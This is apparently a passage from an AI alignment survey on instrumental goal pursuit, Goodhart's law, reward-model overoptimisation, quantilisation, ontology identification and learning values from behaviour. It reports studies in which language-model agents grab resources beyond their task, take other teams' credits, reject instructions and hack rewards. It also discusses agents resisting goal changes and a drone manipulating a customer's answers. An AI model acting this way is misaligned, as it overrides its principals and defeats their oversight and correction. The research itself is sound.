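In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the first and last of these stages. So reinforcement learning doesn't always increase such responses, though this type of training may be a mild test, because rewarding correct answers in mathematics gives a model little reason to gather resources. The height of the peak is uncertain, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of responses at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final model.

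The tasks also measure what a model writes, and some invite the behaviour. In one, the model is told to make a climate conference succeed although influential sceptics plan to attend, and asked to include "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested actions instead, by putting seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer for 2,800 routine tasks. They looked for actions that gained access or resources beyond what the task needed. A judge model flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. Threatening to terminate models that failed too many tests didn't raise the overall rate. The corrected rates ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started tasks before anyone had assigned them. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's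 flagged behaviour to hallucination rather than strategy.

They scored resistance to new instructions separately, and it was far more common. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of security alerts that told it to abandon its work, even though they contained the correct code. It argued that an attacker could have copied the code, and that a genuine alert would not arrive as a user message. Rejecting the alerts could be a sensible precaution against fraud, so it is weak evidence that the model was protecting its goal.

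The best evidence about motive comes from Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits to cover a shortfall. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. By changing one feature of the tasks at a time, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could see what made shortcuts more common:

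| Change | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rule against it vague | +4.8 |
| Describe the task as critical | 0.0 |
| Permit the shortcut but make it useless, compared with permitting a useful one | −7.6 |

The last row supports an instrumental explanation, because the models had permission in both cases and only the usefulness of the shortcut differed. The models were pursuing a goal on a small scale, for a task that somebody had assigned. None had a chance to gain anything like absolute power, so the results provide little evidence about catastrophic goal pursuit. Developers have also released more capable models since then.

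In most runs, the models didn't take the shortcut, even when it was the only way to finish. When each was short 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took them from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck.

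## Maximising an imperfect goal without limit

In Thorstad's example, an agent that values green tea a little too highly seems unlikely to do much harm. Whether a small error in a goal stays harmless depends partly on how hard the agent pursues the goal. Designers often give an agent a proxy, a stated or measured goal that stands in for what they want, as clicks stand in for enjoyment. A proxy can guide modest improvements well but still lead to bad results when an agent searches for the highest possible score.

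This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Tampering with the measure can cause this, but the law also applies without tampering.

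### Goals that leave something out

Suppose an agent divides ten units of a resource between two goods, x and y. People value both, and the true value is √x + √y. The proxy counts only x, so it equals √x.

| x | y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An agent that starts with 1 unit in x and 9 in y raises both the proxy and the true value as it moves units from y to x, until it has 5 in each. After that, each move lowers the true value, because the loss from y is greater than the gain from x. Moving the last unit raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84. Someone who watched only the first four moves would conclude that the proxy worked well.

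The damage is small here because y can't fall below zero. Suppose instead that y is savings, the agent can borrow, and each unit of debt lowers the true value by 1. With 110 units of x and a debt of 100, the proxy is 10.5 and the true value is −89.5. With 10,010 units of x and a debt of 10,000, the proxy is about 100 and the true value about −9,900. The proxy has no maximum, so the agent never has a reason to stop borrowing.

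*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem in general. In its model, the world has L attributes, such as x and y, and people always prefer more of each. The attributes share limited resources, so they cannot all increase indefinitely. The proxy covers only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

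The first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could score higher by taking a little more from that attribute and giving it to one the proxy counts.

The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of true value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. If this holds, the agent will eventually push true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on which omitted attribute it is or on how the agent optimises.

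The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. In the example with debt, the benefit of another unit of x shrinks towards zero, while another unit of debt always lowers the true value by 1. If the true value were x + y, moving a unit between them would change nothing, and the agent could go on for ever without doing harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, their total is 16. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximising the proxy instead lowers the total to 14.1 and leaves no diversity or well-being.

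One remedy is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But designers often omit attributes because they can't list them all, which also makes it hard to tell the agent what to leave alone.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. When x is 1 and y is 9, another unit of x is worth more than another unit of y, so a proxy that counts only x does good. Once both are 5, people should stop the agent or give it a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that changing the proxy in small steps like this raises the true value if the agent doesn't waste resources and the proxy covers whatever matters most at the time. People must react before the agent goes too far, and the agent must let them change its goal. An agent that judges the future by its present goal will usually resist such a change.

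### When the measure is the goal plus an error

A proxy can also fail by being inaccurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error. An agent keeps the candidates with the highest M, and stronger optimisation means keeping a smaller fraction of all candidates. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

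To see why, compare a good candidate, for which G is 1, with a bad one, for which G is 0. To score above 10, the good candidate needs an error of more than 9 and the bad one needs an error of more than 10. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is than the bad one to pass each threshold, assuming that the error doesn't depend on the goal.

| Distribution of the error | M above 2 | M above 10 | M above 100 |
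|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 15,000 | about 10⁴³ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (chance of exceeding x is 1/x³) | 8 | 1.4 | 1.03 |

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that the good candidate's advantage matters more as the threshold rises, so stronger selection keeps helping. If the goal G and the error ξ are both normal with equal variance, the expected goal rises half as much as the measure. A measure of 4 above average means an expected goal of 2 above average, and a measure of 10 means 5.

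With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same, so selection eventually stops helping. For goals spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an average error of 0.1, the expected goal rises to 0.90 and stays there. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.

Power-law errors have heavy tails, so an error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a candidate's enormous score except that its error was enormous. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal value of the selected candidate first rises, then falls back to the average of candidates chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart because the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, a very high score usually does mean the candidate is very good.

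A high overall correlation gives little protection against heavy tails. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.99 it can be counterproductive to keep fewer than the top 14 per cent, and that keeping the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulated a content recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations would shift the user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal over 100,000 settings of the algorithm. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal.

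### Errors that depend on the goal

If errors are independent of the goal, even heavy-tailed errors can at most erase the gains from selection. Selection can do unlimited damage only if the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse candidates have errors with heavier tails. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, so the measure looks equally reliable everywhere. But the highest scores come from the worst candidates, and as selection gets stronger, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

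Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two kinds of dependence. In one, G and ξ are normal and correlated, and G varies more than ξ. The expected goal still rises for ever, at a rate of

(Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var ξ + 2 Cov)

for each unit of the measure, where Cov is the covariance of G and ξ. With variances of 4 and 1, the rate is 0.8 if the two are independent, 0.71 if the covariance is 1, and 1 if it is −1. The correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks to zero, but the goal keeps improving, so they call this benign.

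The assumption about variances is essential, because thin tails alone are not enough to make a proxy safe. If the goal's variance is 1, the error's variance is 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the same formula gives a rate of −0.25, so stronger selection makes the outcome worse without limit.

In the second kind, the errors have heavy tails and large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. The goal averages 1 and has a floor of 0. In one version, selecting for a measure above 100 lowers the expected goal to about 0.0001. At a threshold this high, a lighter tail lowers it further, to about 0.000001, because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a low goal. As in the example with x and y, only the floor keeps the expected goal from falling below 0.

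### Experiments on overoptimisation

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between answers and scores new answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes these scores too high. Because human judgements were expensive, they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

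The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used KL divergence, which is zero if the trained model gives every answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two diverge. Writing d for its square root, they found that for the best of n answers

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. They fitted this curve using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score, but the size of the model in training made little difference to where the peak came.

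Newer experiments show the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using a weaker judge model to score each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger judge checked progress every 20 steps. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting, reduced this fall to 16.4 points. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

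Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimising against a proxy trained on M comparisons. If K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

K limits how selective the trained model can be, and log M limits how much information it can have about which answers are better. Developers should therefore raise K roughly in line with log M, because raising it further adds risk but little gain. The law closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It implies that doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

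Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every score. The scores are all wrong, but they still rank the answers correctly, so optimising the proxy does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for some common methods the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point.

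If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising, so its decline in the experiments needs an explanation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined two public reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They suspect that the errors depend on quality, for instance because whatever earns an undeserved high score also makes an answer worse. They couldn't rule out heavier tails in the reward models of Gao and colleagues.

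### Accepting less than the maximum

A satisficing agent accepts any option that scores above a threshold, instead of looking for the best. In the example with x and y, an agent that needs a proxy score of only 2.2 can stop at x = 5 and y = 5. But x = 10 and y = 0 also passes, and the rule doesn't favour either option. The agent could even build a maximiser, since that would easily reach the threshold. A demanding threshold brings back the problem with tails, because picking at random from everything above it is the case El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed.

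In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise rule called quantilisation. The designers choose a base distribution of actions that they trust, such as the actions a person would probably take. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1 per cent, each action in the top group becomes 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and every other action becomes impossible. As long as no action's harm is counted as less than zero, the expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of an action drawn from the base distribution.

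Suppose a person would take a disastrous action once in a million decisions. A maximiser takes that action every time if it scores highest, but a 1 per cent quantiliser takes it at most once in 10,000 decisions. The designers only need to know that the person seldom causes the disaster, not what the disaster is.

Whether once in 10,000 is acceptable depends on the disaster, and a small q can give up all the benefit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system with three possible outputs. Two are common, with probabilities of 49 per cent each and qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 per cent and a quality of 0.4, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the highest score. The better of the two common outputs comes second. A quantiliser would achieve these average qualities:

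| Top fraction | Chance of the bad output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the baseline) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2% or less | 100% | 0.40 |

A designer who kept lowering q would see results improve and then collapse, even though the quantiliser's guarantee would hold throughout. Demski and Garrabrant warn of this, and ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. They also point out that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers. In response to a related worry, MIRI says that a quantiliser would avoid handing over to a maximiser if the base distribution made doing so sufficiently unlikely.

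Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If the agent quantilises each of two decisions separately at 1 per cent, a harmful pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely. With ten decisions, the factor rises to 10²⁰. Turner and Tadepalli's results on power-seeking also cover quantilisers. If the base distribution treats all outcomes alike, choosing from the top fraction doesn't remove the tendency to seek power.

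*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's mistakes. Quantilisation has the best guarantee if there is a limit to how much the proxy can underestimate an action. If only overestimation is limited, either copying the demonstrations or maximising the proxy has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only copying has any guarantee.

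Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three tasks, but only the 1 per cent quantiliser on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

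### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. They maximise the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. They hope the reward model is accurate for answers like those the original model gives.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty works if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value. As the developers relax the penalty, the true value rises without limit, provided it has no upper bound. The penalty can fail completely if the errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, and a model changes its behaviour so that one answer in 10,000 has an error above a million. Its average reward rises by at least 100, while the true value hardly changes. The KL divergence is only about 0.003, because the model behaves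 normally the rest of the time. By choosing rarer and more extreme errors, a model can gain any amount of reward with almost no divergence.

Quantilisation would block this trick because it limits the increase in each action's probability, whereas KL divergence limits the average change in behaviour. The original model produces such an error with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and a 1 per cent quantiliser could raise that to at most 10⁻¹⁶.

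Even when errors are light-tailed, it matters whether they are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues imagine a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Strong selection on this proxy picks mostly middling outputs with errors that inflate their scores, so the expected quality of the selected outputs can't rise much above 1. If errors of the same size affected all outputs equally, expected quality would rise without limit.

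In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score a model could reach at a given distance. A short distance isn't always safe either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on training a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but were less often correct.

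### An argument for limiting optimisation itself

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its stated objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are finite.
2. The stated objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers want.
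3. Under strong optimisation, such gaps can make a system's behaviour progressively worse by the developers' standards. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the tail of the error and find out in advance where this begins.
4. A capable agent would also have instrumental reasons to resist correction, so people might not be able to reverse the damage.

They conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the capacity of their models.

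The third step is stronger as a warning than as a prediction. Maier and colleagues call strong Goodhart a plausible default because errors in a complex goal can grow in many directions. But the theorems they rely on cover particular distributions, and a tail of unknown weight may be light. Developers can also find some turning points during training, as Yang and colleagues did with a stronger judge. But that judge is still only a better proxy, and finding a turning point after passing it helps only if developers can still go back to an earlier version.

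The proposed limits are subject to the same uncertainty as the systems they are meant to restrain, because nobody can tell how large a safety margin to leave without knowing where the turning point is. The legal model's accuracy was already falling by step 30 of 476, so stopping halfway would have been far too late. Restricting capacity may not help much either. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one, and that making the reward model smaller lowered the gold score.

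## Writing down or learning the goal

Proxies fail because they differ from what people want, but the diamond maximiser problem shows why replacing them with a goal simple enough to state exactly isn't sufficient. In Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, the task is to specify a program that, on an impossibly large but finite computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. A carbon atom is defined as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. Utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state.

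The problem doesn't involve human values, so their complexity can't explain why it is hard. Some of the difficulty comes from the agent being part of its world, where it can damage itself or meet other agents that predict it. Arbital therefore adds an easier version, also unsolved, in which the computer stands outside the physical world and no other agent predicts it. The remaining difficulty is ontology identification, the problem of connecting a goal to the agent's own model of the world. An ontology is the set of basic things and properties an agent uses to describe the world.

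### Finding diamonds in a world model

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts. A designer knows what the output means, because it has to match the signal from a camera, but doesn't know what happens inside the program. A program that predicts the camera perfectly may contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in it. If the designer rewarded pictures of diamonds, the agent would forge the pictures. The wider goals that Wyeth and Hutter gave AIXI don't help, because they too refer only to actions and percepts.

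The same difficulty arises with trained networks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that looks for actions leading to good pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may well represent the tampering, since that helps it predict the pictures, but its developers need a way to extract that information.

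Designers could instead fix the form of the hypotheses in advance. For example, designers who know about atoms but not nuclei might allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms, each with a number for its element and a list of its bonds. A short program could then count the atoms numbered 6 that are bonded to four others numbered 6.

The agent later sees evidence of nuclear physics, but none of its hypotheses includes protons. The simplest explanation it has is that its camera is connected to an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics. Diamonds inside the simulation don't count, because they aren't made of atoms numbered 6. The agent therefore tries to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation, and nobody can predict what it would do in ours.

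Adding nuclear hypotheses to the list doesn't fix this unless the counting program can find diamonds in the worlds they describe. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the world is nuclear, but the program finds no diamonds in any nuclear world. The agent then prefers a plan that makes one diamond if the world is classical, which is worth 0.001, to a plan that makes a million diamonds if the world is nuclear, which is worth nothing.

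A person would conclude that carbon atoms had turned out to be nuclei with six protons. No formula captures this step, and it can involve a value judgement. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than carbon-12 but forms the same bonds. Designers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have said whether both should count. The agent could ask them, but it would first have to find its designers in the new model, where it faces the same problem.

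### Translating a goal between models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a way to automatically translate an agent's utility function from the states of an old model to those of a new model the agent now believes. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the world between states with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. De Blanc looked for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

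To choose φ, he also looks for a map back, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. If T₀ and T₁ are the effects of an action in the old and new models, the maps should make

T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀φ and T₀ ≈ φT₁φ⁻¹

for every action. In words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting in the new model. The two models should also agree about observations. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

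In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the new second and fourth positions to the old second and third. It split the new middle position about equally between those two old positions. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other position had 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had valued the four positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same map would have given the five positions utilities of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

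De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The two corridors are also nearly the same, whereas classical and quantum physics have much less structure in common. The map depends only on structure, not on what the designers care about. If it sends carbon-12 and carbon-14 to the old category "carbon", both get the same utility, whether or not the designers would have wanted that.

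*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation, a linear function that turns one description into another exactly. For example, adding the number of carbon-12 atoms to the number of carbon-14 atoms gives the number of carbon atoms in a description that doesn't distinguish the two. No function does the reverse, because the total doesn't determine how many atoms there are of each kind.

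### An agent that is uncertain about its goal

If designers can't write the goal down, they might have the agent learn it, an approach called value learning. In the agent that Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, designed, a probability distribution over utility functions takes the place of a fixed one. It chooses the action

arg max{a} Σ{h} P(h | a) Σ{U} P(U | h) U(h)

where h ranges over the possible complete histories, P(h | a) is the probability of h if the agent now takes action a, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h.

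*value learners and wireheading*, a post on the LessWrong forum, illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. The customer is equally likely to want it at either place. If the drone chooses the right place, the sandwich is worth 1 at home and 0.6 at work, because it arrives at work cold. A sandwich in the wrong place is worth nothing. Flying to the home without asking has an expected value of 0.5. Asking first has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8, so the drone asks.

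But the drone can also influence the answer, much as Everitt and Hutter's chess-playing agent could rig its sensor. If it asks "You'd like it at home, wouldn't you?", the customer always agrees. If the designers' rule for P(U | h) treats every answer as true, this question leads to an expected utility of 1, and the drone prefers it to the honest question. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) studies when agents have a reason to steer their own learning like this, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason.

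A drone with consistent beliefs would also behave better. It would know that the customer agrees whatever they want, so it would learn nothing from asking the leading question and would be left with 0.5. In general, whatever a consistent Bayesian agent does, its present probability for each utility function equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The agent therefore can't expect to push its beliefs towards an easier goal. But its designers must specify how people's words and actions depend on what they want.

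### Learning from what people do

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 as the problem of finding the reward function that an observed agent is maximising. Researchers usually assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so. Learning the reward from behaviour spares designers from stating it themselves, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

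Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to give a machine its goals. A robot that watches someone get their morning coffee may learn the goal of getting coffee for itself instead of for the person. And someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long, as a good teacher would.

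Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Let θ be 0.49, so that staples are slightly better. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1 from her own work, but the robot sees that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Making one of each is better for her whenever

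1 + 50 > 92(1 − θ) and 1 + 50 > 92θ,

which means that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes people always act optimally on their own is therefore assuming something that a helpful human has reason to violate.

In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated the reward function better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. It learned most when it expected its teacher to be fairly rational but not perfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path for the robot to tell them apart.

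The game assumes that the human knows θ, and finding the best pair of policies requires both players to agree in advance how to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this agreement clearly infeasible in reality. The robot also needs a correct account of how the human's actions follow from θ.

### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Doubling every reward changes nothing, for example, and neither does adding a constant to all of them. A less obvious case starts with any function Φ that gives each state a number. Let

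r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. The bonus for arriving in a state cancels against the charge for leaving it, so every policy's value changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour leaves this much open even if the observer knows the discount factor, how the world works and how the person turns values into choices.

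The ambiguity matters when the world changes. Suppose a courier's true reward is 1 for taking the bridge and 2 for taking the ferry. A shaped version adds 10 to the bridge because it leads to the north bank, and subtracts 10 for leaving the north bank. Ignoring discounting, the totals are still 1 and 2, so an observer can't tell the two reward functions apart. Then the city reroutes the bridge to the south bank, where leaving has no penalty. The ferry is still better under the true reward, by 2 to 1, but a machine that had learned the shaped version would take the bridge, because its shaped reward is now 11.

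If the observer doesn't know the discount factor or the person's beliefs, still more explanations fit the person's behavior. Someone who refuses cake may dislike it or may wrongly think it is stale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers make an assumption about one unknown so they can infer another. With a tennis player, they can assume the goal is to win and infer what the player believes about each serve. In other cases, they assume beliefs are accurate and infer the rewards.

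More varied observations of an agent can help identify its goal. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can in principle do this by placing the agent in environments designed for the purpose, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recounts. The result requires that the agent act optimally and carry its goal over perfectly to each new environment, and that the observer be able to see everything. According to the 2026 paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

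Mistakes can be informative if they follow a known pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If an observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero, the observer can eventually infer the learner's favourite action in each state, but not how the other actions rank. If the learner instead follows a fixed formula that makes better actions more likely, the observer can also estimate how much better they are.

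### Cake, fruit and the missing model of mistakes

The most common such formula is the softmax rule. For a choice between cake and fruit, it is

P(cake) = 1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the utility of cake minus the utility of fruit, and β measures how rational the person is. With β at 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the better option more and more reliably. Suppose someone picks cake 7 times in 10. The rule fits whenever βd = ln(0.7/0.3), which is about 0.85. To find out what the person would choose without the limit on rationality, keep d and let the person always take the option with the higher utility:

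| Rationality β | Utility difference d | Picks cake now | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% | Always cake |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 70% | Always cake |
| −1 | −0.85 | 70% | Always fruit |

Watching the person for longer would confirm the 70 per cent figure but would not show which row is right. The first two rows lead to the same choice here but to different choices in other cases. If buying the cake reduced somebody else's utility by 2 units, a machine that counted everyone equally would buy it under the second row but not under the first. The third row describes a dieter who wants fruit but usually gives in to cake.

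Mindermann and Armstrong proved in 2018 that the problem is general, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Knowing everything a person would do therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Whatever policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

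The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations, as AIXI does. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program and show that this doesn't help:

1. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy contain the information needed to produce it, since applying one to the other gives the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself.
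2. Three empty explanations are almost that short. The person may want nothing and follow the policy blindly. They may want only to follow the policy and do so perfectly. Or they may want only to depart from it and fail every time.
3. For any explanation, a planner that reverses the reward function before using it, combined with the reversed reward function, produces the same behaviour. The two reversals add only a few symbols, so a person's real goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

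The third row of the table shows such a reversal. As with AIXI, the result depends on the choice of programming language, which here must make operations like reversal short to write. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument that simplicity fails to separate a goal from its opposite doesn't depend on this conjecture.

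People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Requiring β to be positive, for instance, removes the third row. But anyone using that requirement would also misread the dieter, so a useful assumption has to specify when people act against their own preferences.

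The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a machine with unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even with these, he considers the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants wide open. Researchers usually choose between models by how well they predict, but that doesn't help here because the table already predicts perfectly. A machine that follows the table will only imitate the person, and to do better it needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Asking the person adds no information, because the table already contains every answer they would give.

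Christiano accepts that simple models of error work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city. He adds that the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone is looking for. Some philosophers would instead consider what a person would want with more information and time, but this has its own problems.

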